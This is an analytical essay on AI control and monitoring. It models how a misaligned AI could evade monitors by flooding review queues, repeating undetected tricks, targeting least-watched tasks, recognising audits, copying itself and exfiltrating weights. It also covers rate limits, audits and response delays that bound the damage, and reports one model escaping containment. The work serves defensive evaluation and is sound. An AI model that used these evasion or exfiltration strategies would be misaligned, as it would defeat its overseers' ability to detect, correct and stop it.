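Reviewers will almost certainly catch something in the larger bursts, but how much this helps depends on when they read the queue. If actions wait for review before taking effect, operators can hold the whole batch after the first catch, and none of the 1,000 attacks succeeds. If reviewers read logs afterwards, 917 attacks have already succeeded unnoticed, and the 83 they caught may also have done their damage. An attacker that put one attack in each batch and was stopped at the first catch would average about one success.

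Harmless decoys can also fill the queue, and the burst allowance b doesn't limit them. With 500 decoys in the queue, the chance of catching one real attack falls to the same 0.08. In either case, evaluators who measured d with a nearly empty queue would be using a value six times too high.

Some alert queues overflow even without an attack. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the records system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened patients' files about 1.8 million times each workday. This raised more than 30,000 alerts a day, far more than privacy officials could check. If they could read 300 a day, they would open about 1% of the alerts, and another 1,000 alerts would lower that only to 0.97%. A burst reduces the catch probability most when reviewers normally just manage to clear the queue. When they are already far behind, the probability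 is low whether or not the attacks come together.

### Misses that go together

Twenty attempts give the safeguards 20 separate chances to catch an AI only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the AI uses the same trick every time, and there is a 50% chance that the safeguards catch that trick 40% of the time and a 50% chance that they never catch it. The average catch probability is 20%, so an evaluator who assumes independence calculates that all 20 attempts escape with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2%. The true probability is about 50%, because the AI has an even chance of having picked a trick that the safeguards never catch.

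When an attacker repeats the same trick, monitoring loses most of its protection against harms that need many successes. The chance of 50 successes before the first catch is 50%, compared with about one in 70,000 when attempts are independent.

Ignoring this kind of variation in d makes the AI look easier to catch than it is whenever k is greater than 1. The chance of escaping k times, (1 − d)^k, rises faster and faster as d falls, so a d below the average helps the attacker more than a d equally far above the average hurts it. When k is 1, the two effects cancel.

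*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes language models that get many tries at mathematics problems or at jailbreaking. On any one problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The average of that chance over many problems can shrink far more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, if enough problems have a success rate per try near zero.

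The same mathematics applies to a monitor. Suppose d, the chance that the monitor catches an attempt, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, depending on the trick the AI uses, and the AI uses the same trick every time. The chance that every attempt goes undetected is 12% if the AI makes 20 attempts, 2.5% if it makes 100 and 1.2% if it makes 200. Doubling the attempts from 100 to 200 only halves the AI's chance of avoiding detection. If d were 0.2 for every trick, 100 attempts would all go undetected in about one in five billion deployments.

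When attacks on real systems are repeated, the successes cluster in some tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in its data, with five different malicious tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost exactly 100%, so attacks on some tasks evidently kept failing.

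Anthropic published a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.68% of the attempts worked. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to work in every scenario, at least one would probably have worked in all 40, but the successes were confined to 27. Clustering helped the defender in both tests because outsiders were attacking a model. When an AI attacks its monitor, clustering of catches helps the AI, because the defender needs at least one catch.

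Adding monitors helps less when they tend to miss the same attacks. Three monitors that each catch 40% of attacks would together catch 78% if their misses were independent. But suppose none of the three can detect half of all attacks, and each independently catches 80% of the rest. Each monitor still catches 40% of all attacks, but together they catch only about 50%.

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to build reliable systems from several versions of one program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with AI agents in place of human programmers. Forty-eight versions of a missile-interception program passed a screening test and then ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.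 Many of the shared failures came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, though it would have fallen below one if the versions had failed independently. Shared failures would probably help an attacker more than this average suggests, because the attacker could search for inputs that defeat every version instead of encountering them by chance.

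AI monitors' mistakes may overlap even more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and identified a risk of correlated failures in oversight. Errors may be even more correlated when one model is asked repeatedly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), averaging 30 estimates from a small model typically achieved only 1% to 3% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

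### An attacker that chooses its tasks

Suppose the catch probability varies evenly across tasks from 0.05 to 0.35, averaging 0.2. An AI that attacks on random tasks gets 20 attempts past the safeguards 1.2% of the time. An AI that can recognise the least-watched tasks faces a catch probability of 0.05 and gets all 20 through 36% of the time. Even an AI that can tell only which half of the tasks is less closely watched faces an average of 0.125 and gets all 20 through 7% of the time.

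An attacker with a small budget can more easily limit itself to actions that are unlikely to be caught. If one in 1,000 of the coding agent's 200,000 actions has a catch probability as low as 0.05, the agent has 200 such opportunities and needs only five. An attacker that wanted thousands of successes would also have to use more closely monitored tasks, which would raise its catch probability towards the average.

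Using the average catch probability can also make the AI look too dangerous, because developers usually watch the most dangerous work most closely. If the average is 0.2 but the AI can do serious harm only on tasks where the catch probability is 0.35, all 20 attempts go uncaught only about 0.02% of the time, less often than the average implies. Evaluators should therefore identify the tasks on which a particular harm is possible and use the lowest catch probability among them.

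The order in which reviewers inspect alerts can also create gaps for an attacker to exploit. Tong and colleagues compared their trained policy with the priority list built into Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector, and with a policy that split the effort evenly over all types of alert. The attacker knew which policy it faced. The fixed priority list did worst, because the attacker could choose attacks that raised rarely inspected alerts. Splitting the effort evenly did significantly better, and the trained policy, which was partly random, did about 50% better than that. Reading the highest-scoring flags first is sensible against attacks that don't adapt to it, but an AI that can predict its own scores could keep them just below the point where reviewers stop reading.

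### Slow responses and combined errors

Evaluators who assume an immediate stop also leave out the successes an AI can add between its first catch and the shutdown. If each attempt has a d = 0.2 chance of being caught and there is no limit on attempts, an AI averages four successes before its first catch. If it makes one attempt an hour and operators take a day to stop it, it makes 24 more attempts. About 19 of those go uncaught, which brings the total to about 23 successes. The same delay adds almost nothing if the AI makes one attempt every four weeks.

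| Evaluators assume | In fact | Quantity | Their estimate | True value | The AI looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | One attempt | Chance of at least one catch, d = 0.05 | 99.4% | 5% | too safe |
| 100 attempts | One attempt | Average successes, d = 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | too dangerous |
| One attempt | 100 attempts | Average successes, d = 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | too safe |
| One attack per batch | 1,000 in one batch | Chance of catching each | 0.5 | 0.08 | too safe |
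| Independent catches | One repeated trick, d = 0.4 or 0 | Chance that 20 attempts all escape | 1.2% | 50% | too safe |
| Random tasks | Least-watched tasks | Chance that 20 attempts all escape | 1.2% | 36% | too safe |
| Random tasks | Best-watched tasks only | Chance that 20 attempts all escape | 1.2% | 0.02% | too dangerous |
| Immediate stop | One-day delay, hourly attempts | Average successes, d = 0.2 | 4 | 23 | too safe |

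Most of the errors make the AI look safer than it is, as we would expect if evaluators start from the simplest assumptions and the attacker exploits whatever they leave out.

Changing one assumption at a time can hide the worst combinations. With d still at 0.2, an AI that makes 100 attempts within an hour averages about four successes if operators stop it at the first catch, before its next action. An AI that attacks once every four weeks also averages about four, even if operators take a day to respond. But if the AI makes 100 attempts within an hour and operators take a day to respond, it averages 80. An evaluator who varied the attack rate and the response time separately would see about four successes each time and conclude that neither mattered.

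*Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a paper on battery simulation, points out that one-at-a-time comparisons can't show interactions because they never change two inputs together. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) accepts such comparisons only for linear models, and could confirm that only 8% of the models in the papers it reviewed were linear. Models of monitoring are nonlinear because the chance of escape involves a power of k and the queue has a fixed capacity.

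### Reporting a curve over the budget

Because nobody knows k, evaluators should publish results for a range of budgets and state the burst, response delay and correlation between attempts they assumed. The table gives an example for an AI with an average catch probability of 0.2 whose operators stop it at the first catch. Each entry is the average number of successes.

| Budget k | Independent attempts on random tasks | One repeated trick, d = 0.4 or 0 | Least-watched tasks, d = 0.05 |
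|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 50.8 | 18.9 |

The effect of a wrong budget depends on the shape of the curve. With independent attempts on random tasks, the curve is flat beyond 20 attempts, so guessing 50 when the truth is 500 causes no meaningful error. With a repeated trick, every extra attempt adds about half a success, so an error in the budget causes a nearly proportional error in the estimated damage. The table also shows that the assumption that deserves the most work depends on the budget. For a single attempt, the choice of task makes some difference and correlation makes none, but at 100 attempts correlation matters most.

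People who test AI systems against outside attackers have started to report results for more than one attacker budget. Anthropic reports that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting a hidden instruction past Claude Fable 5.1 in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in 15. For Opus 5, the figures are 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. CAISI recommends testing with repeated attempts and looking at each task separately, because an average can hide large differences in success rate and damage. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) plots an error rate against the attacker's budget and reports the smallest budget that works.

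*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, comes closest to a full standard. It recommends reporting results at attempt budgets chosen in advance, along with the source of the attacks, the judge, the stopping rule, the dependence among attempts and the uncertainty. It also advises against comparing results for different budgets as if they measured the same thing. For a monitored AI, the stopping rule has to cover operators as well as testers, so a report should say what operators do after a first catch, how long it takes them, and how many attempts the AI could make in that time. It should also say how full the review queue was when evaluators measured d.

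Estimating the correlation requires repeating each attack method many times. Evaluators can then publish the share of all attempts that the safeguards caught next to the share of methods they never caught. Twenty repetitions aren't enough to distinguish a method that the safeguards never catch from one that they catch 1% of the time, since the second would escape all 20 times in 82% of tests. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks and using it to predict results for much larger numbers of attempts. On synthetic data, this needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting a line to the averages. The prediction still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where the most dangerous methods are.

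Grading errors also add up over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that if a grader wrongly labels a share f of failures as successes, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f = 1% and K = 100, the grader would credit 63% of attacks that never work with at least one success. A success curve that rises steadily with K may therefore reflect grading errors rather than the attacker's ability, so evaluators should check by hand the successes that determine its upper end.

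### Whether worst-case assumptions rule out useful systems

Developers may object that pessimistic curves will make any useful system look unusable. An attacker that knows the weakest tasks, repeats an undetectable trick and finishes before anyone responds would defeat almost any affordable monitor, but current AIs may be unable to do all of this. A developer that had to pass such a test would either give up a valuable system or learn to ignore it, and neither would make people safer.

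Pessimistic tests can give very different results from ordinary ones. Fable 5.1's 1.0% came from a benchmark of fixed attacks. A stronger automated attacker, which had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, succeeded at least once in 38 of them. These runs did not include safeguards designed specifically for such attacks. Anthropic published the results as a stress test, and said that such tests reflect "a deliberately permissive threat model" because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment in advance and risk detection when they try repeatedly.

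The pessimistic curve for a monitored AI needn't decide alone whether a developer can use the system. But a developer that publishes several curves could point to the most favorable one, so it should say before the test which curve it will use for each decision. For a reversible harm that takes many successes, the developer might rely on a curve fitted to the correlation it has measured. For an AI copying its own weights, the developer should use the catch probability on the least-watched task that gives access to those weights, and a budget as small as one.

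Pessimistic cases also help developers decide what to fix. In the earlier example, an AI makes 100 attempts in an hour while operators need a day to respond, and it averages 80 successes. Doubling the catch probability from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces that average to 60, but responding fast enough to stop the AI the first time it is caught reduces it to 4, so a faster response helps more. A developer that considered only an AI that attacks once every four weeks would have concluded the opposite, because doubling the catch probability reduces that AI's average successes from 4 to 1.5 and a faster response barely affects them.

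Overestimating the attacker's budget can make a defence less effective. In the fraud test by Tong and colleagues, the defender did better by slightly underestimating the budget, because a defence built for a strong attacker didn't take full advantage of a weak one. In the intrusion test, overestimating was slightly better. A developer therefore can't assume that planning for the largest budget it can imagine will produce the safest defence.

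A pessimistic curve is also rarely equally bad across all of a system's tasks. Suppose the coding agent fails the worst-case test only on the 1% of its tasks that involve access to model weights. The developer could give those tasks to people or to a trusted model and keep using the agent for the other 99%.

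## Can defenders impose a limit instead of assuming one?

A developer can't tell from a curve over the budget k where its own AI would fall. Operators can sometimes settle part of this by building a limit into the system. If payment software refuses an AI's eleventh payment of the day, the AI can make at most ten harmful payments a day, however reckless or patient it is. This gives the evaluator an upper limit on k without guessing at the AI's motives.

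A limit like this is also easier to test than a motive. Evaluators can write a simple script that requests payments as fast as possible and check that the eleventh fails. The AI takes no part in this test, so it can't distort the result by recognising the test and behaving well.

### Limiting consequential actions

A cap on an AI's actions works better when it covers only the small class that could do serious damage, such as merging code into a live product, changing access permissions or sending data outside the company. Operators can count every action in that class, including harmless ones. Most of the coding agent's work consists of reading files and running tests, so a tight limit on consequential actions could leave most of its work unaffected. A cap on all actions does little good, since any of the actions it allows could be harmful.

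The leaky bucket suits this purpose. Let r and b now stand for the rate and burst of consequential actions that the software allows. If operators stop the agent L minutes after its first harmful action, it can take at most

rL + b

consequential actions in that time, and in the worst case all of them are harmful. With r = 2 a minute, b = 10 and L = 30 minutes, the limit is 2 × 30 + 10 = 70.

The figure of 70 assumes that the safeguards catch the first harmful action. If they never catch one, nobody responds, and at two a minute the agent could take about 400,000 consequential actions in 20 weeks. If every consequential action is harmful and the safeguards catch each with probability d = 0.2, the agent averages four successes before the first catch. It then averages up to 56 more in the half hour before operators stop it, so almost all of the damage in this worst case comes from the response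 delay.

Operators can take L out of the formula by refilling the bucket only when a reviewer clears an earlier action. Network engineers use a similar scheme, credit-based flow control, in which a sender may transmit only as much as the receiver has room for. With b = 20, the agent could never have more than 20 unreviewed consequential actions, even if review stopped for a weekend. But the agent has to stop whenever reviewers fall behind, so if they can examine 50 actions a week, it can take only about 50 consequential actions a week.

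### Response times in practice

In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic and sending the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Those people still had to decide what to do, so 30 minutes is an optimistic value for L.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a stricter procedure. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

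OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system refuses the job's next request to the model, and the delay comes from a cache in the authorisation step. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default. Refusing requests stops the model from choosing new actions, but a program it has already started might keep running until operators shut that down too.

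Automatic stops can fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in September in which an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and nobody stopped the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

The table applies these delays to an agent with r = 2 per minute and b = 10. The limits are hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents may not have such a cap.

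| What the delay includes | L | Most consequential actions |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's halt alone | 35 seconds | 11 |
| March target for sending serious cases to people | 30 minutes | 70 |
| August targets for alert and decision, plus the halt | about 61 minutes | 131 |
| September incident, from first action to manual stop | up to 168 minutes | 346 |

The August figure excludes any time before the monitors notice something. To keep the limit at 70 through a delay as long as September's, operators would have to allow only about one consequential action every three minutes. They should therefore choose r to account for a failed shutdown as well as the target response time. With a 35-second response, ten of the 11 possible actions come from the burst allowance, so reducing r further would hardly help and operators should reduce b instead.

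### Limits on outbound data

Some harms depend on how much data leaves the network. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and outbound traffic is limited to one megabyte a second. Copying them all out would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Operators who respond within 30 minutes would lose at most 1.8 gigabytes, or 0.18% of the weights, which is probably of little use to anyone. Even with September's 168-minute delay, they would lose only about 1%.

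If the AI can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the margin shrinks and the copy takes 2.9 days. The limit also doesn't help against a slow leak that nobody notices. The stolen data accumulates, as it does when spyware copies a very large key, and a developer can't replace a model's weights as easily as a key. If the weights stay valuable for four months, the cap has to be below about 96 kilobytes a second to keep a full terabyte from leaving in that time.

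The US Defense Department faced a similar choice with covert channels, which let a program pass information through a part of the computer not designed for communication. A program might do this by varying how busy it keeps the processor. In its 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, the department considered a covert channel's bandwidth high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many older terminals. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, because eliminating them all could be very expensive. But it still wanted systems to be able to audit the use of any channel that could carry more than one bit in ten seconds.

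One megabyte per second is eight million times the one bit per second that was usually acceptable under the Orange Book. At one bit per second, leaking a terabyte would take about 250,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. A data limit therefore protects model weights well but does almost nothing to protect a password. Operators have to set the limit according to the smallest secret they want it to protect, and keep smaller ones away from the AI.

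The strictest data limit is zero. Campbell (2026) reported in October that OpenAI would no longer let its frontier models go online during training (*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This limit is harder to apply to an agent that has to look things up or write to customers.

### Contact budgets and expiring tokens

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built limits of this kind for AI agents that contact one another. In their system, SAGA, people register their agents with a central service called the Provider. Each owner writes a contact policy that sets which other agents may contact their agent and how many one-time keys each of them can have. For example, a policy could allow any email agent from a particular company at most ten keys.

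When one agent wants to contact another, the Provider checks the policy, gives the first agent one key and reduces the remaining allowance by one. The receiving agent then issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. It checks the token at every request and refuses service once either limit is reached. To continue, the first agent needs another key.

Together, the two limits cap the total number of requests. With ten keys and 50 requests per token, an agent can make 500 requests before the owner has to extend its allowance. If the owner notices abuse earlier, they can block the agent from getting new keys, and its current token will stop working when it expires. Allowing more requests per token means the agent contacts the Provider less often, but someone who takes over the agent can do more damage. In tests on scheduling meetings, submitting expense reports and writing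 together, the system added little overhead and didn't reduce the agents' success at their tasks.

Like a network regulator, SAGA counts requests without judging what is in them, so all 500 could be harmful.

Copies are also hard to count properly in this design. Syros and colleagues consider an agent that copies itself and gives the copy its keys and tokens. Copies that use the same token share its allowance, because the receiving agent counts requests against the token. But a rule that allows ten keys applies to each registered agent that matches it, so 1,000 matching agents could ask for 10,000 keys. The receiving agent's total stock of keys then limits how many they can get. SAGA also assumes that only verified people can register agents, since an AI that could register new ones by itself could keep collecting new allowances.

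### Auditing the software that enforces the limit

An AI that is good at hacking might attack the counter instead of obeying the limit. In SAGA, whoever controlled the Provider could hand out extra keys or ignore the contact policies. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) compares several defences against a compromised Provider.

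The most secure defence runs many copies of the Provider and requires a large majority to agree on every decision. It works as long as fewer than a third of the copies are compromised, but its capacity for the most common requests is only about 1% of ordinary SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps about 95% of the original capacity, and auditing keeps about 85%. Laws and colleagues also propose a mixture that reserves the resource-intensive protection for the agents with the most privileges.

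Their audits are requests with known correct answers. An auditor might register two agents whose policies forbid them to talk, then check that the Provider refuses to connect them. Suppose the auditor makes m checks in every cycle of length δ, the Provider misbehaves on a share α of requests, and a check that meets misbehaviour detects it with probability q. Each check then finds something with probability αq. If the checks are independent, at least one of the m checks in a cycle succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − αq)^m, so the average time to detection is

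δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

Laws and colleagues use four checks every 15 seconds and assume a check never misses (q = 1). The table adds an invented workload of ten ordinary requests a second.

| Share of requests handled wrongly (α) | Average time to detection | Requests handled wrongly by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 seconds | 150 |
| 10% | 44 seconds | 44 |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 38 |
| 0.1% | 63 minutes | 38 |

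A Provider that misbehaves less often takes longer to detect, but the number of requests it mishandles before detection levels off at about 38. There are 150 ordinary requests for every four checks, so a Provider that misbehaves at random will do so on a check about once for every 37.5 ordinary requests it mishandles. Doubling the number of checks would halve that figure. This is better for defenders than the result for counting flags, where an attacker could get more done before detection by slowing down, up to a point.

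This works only if the Provider cannot tell an audit from an ordinary request. Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use the same software as everyone else and copy ordinary users' timing and habits. Audits are harder to disguise from an AI that can read the whole task and judge whether it looks real. If the attacker recognised 99% of the checks and behaved well on those, the number of requests it mishandled before detection would rise from about 38 to about 3,750. Developers can avoid the problem by auditing a random sample of real work after the AI has finished it. The AI then has nothing to recognise, but reviewers no longer know the right answer in advance.

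### What gets past the counter

A limit applies only to actions that the software counts. If an agent can run its own scripts, one command might delete a thousand files, so a cap on commands would do little to limit the damage. Operators get a more reliable count by placing the limit where the damage would happen, such as in the database, the payment system or the network gateway. They also need to count the right quantity, because a limit of ten payments a day is weak if each payment can be for any amount.

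Some activity may bypass the safeguards. Published assessments and developers' own reports have found that monitoring is partial and that companies sample some kinds of work much more heavily than others. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, attribute several recent incidents to weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment. They want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously, with access similar to an employee's, and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Such evaluators could also check whether every route to a consequential action passes through a counter, which outsiders testing the model through its public interface can't do. The first two embedded assessments were short and covered a narrow range of activity.

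Incomplete coverage can weaken a limit more than a monitor. An agent that doesn't know which of its consequential actions are unmonitored risks being seen on every attempt, even if the monitor sees only 90% of them. But if a limit covers 90% of the routes to an action, an agent that finds one of the others can use it as often as it likes. Operators can reduce this danger by denying access by default, so that a route nobody thought about stays closed. OpenAI's August account describes network controls designed so that a single compromise doesn't open a way to the internet.

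### One limit for all copies

Limits have to cover all copies of the agent together. If 1,000 copies each have a separate bucket with r = 2 actions per minute and b = 10 actions, they can take 70,000 consequential actions in half an hour. If each copy can also send one megabyte a second, the 1,000 copies could send out different parts of a terabyte of weights in 17 minutes, while a single copy would need 11.6 days.

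A single shared bucket brings the total back to 70 actions, but each copy would then get one consequential action about every eight hours. One copy could also use up the whole group's allowance. A developer might compromise by giving the group 100 actions a minute and a burst of 200. Each copy could then take a consequential action every ten minutes on average, and the group could take at most 3,200 in half an hour. This is less than a twentieth of the total with separate buckets, though it may still be far too many to prevent some harms.

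### The cost to useful work

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. A counter needs almost none, but it can slow honest work. Suppose the coding agent normally takes 30 consequential actions in a ten-hour day, and operators set r at three an hour and b at ten. This limit matches the agent's average rate and allows at most 11 such actions in any half hour. But if a task requires 40 merges at once, the last will wait ten hours. Raising b to 40 removes the wait but increases the half-hour limit to 41.

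People under deadline pressure will probably ask for exceptions, and each exception makes it less certain that the limit holds. Operators can use records of honest work to set the limit high enough that the agent rarely reaches it, and investigate when it does. An AI that wanted to avoid attention would then have to stay below the limit, which would give the monitors more time to catch it.

### Harms that need only one action

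A limit cannot prevent a harm that takes only one action unless the limit is zero. For example, if an agent can publish a model's weights with a single change of permissions, a cap of one such change a year is still too high. Operators have to block actions like this unless a person approves each one. Because the person checks the action before it takes effect, there is no response delay.

Approval still depends on the person recognising a harmful request. If approvers wrongly accept one harmful request in 20, and operators stop the AI at the first refusal, the AI has a 5% chance of getting a harmful request accepted, however many it had planned. If operators let the AI continue after each refusal, that chance rises to 64% over 20 requests, assuming the approvers' mistakes are independent. An approver who sees hundreds of routine requests a day may also stop reading them closely, so developers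 need to keep the list of actions that require approval short.
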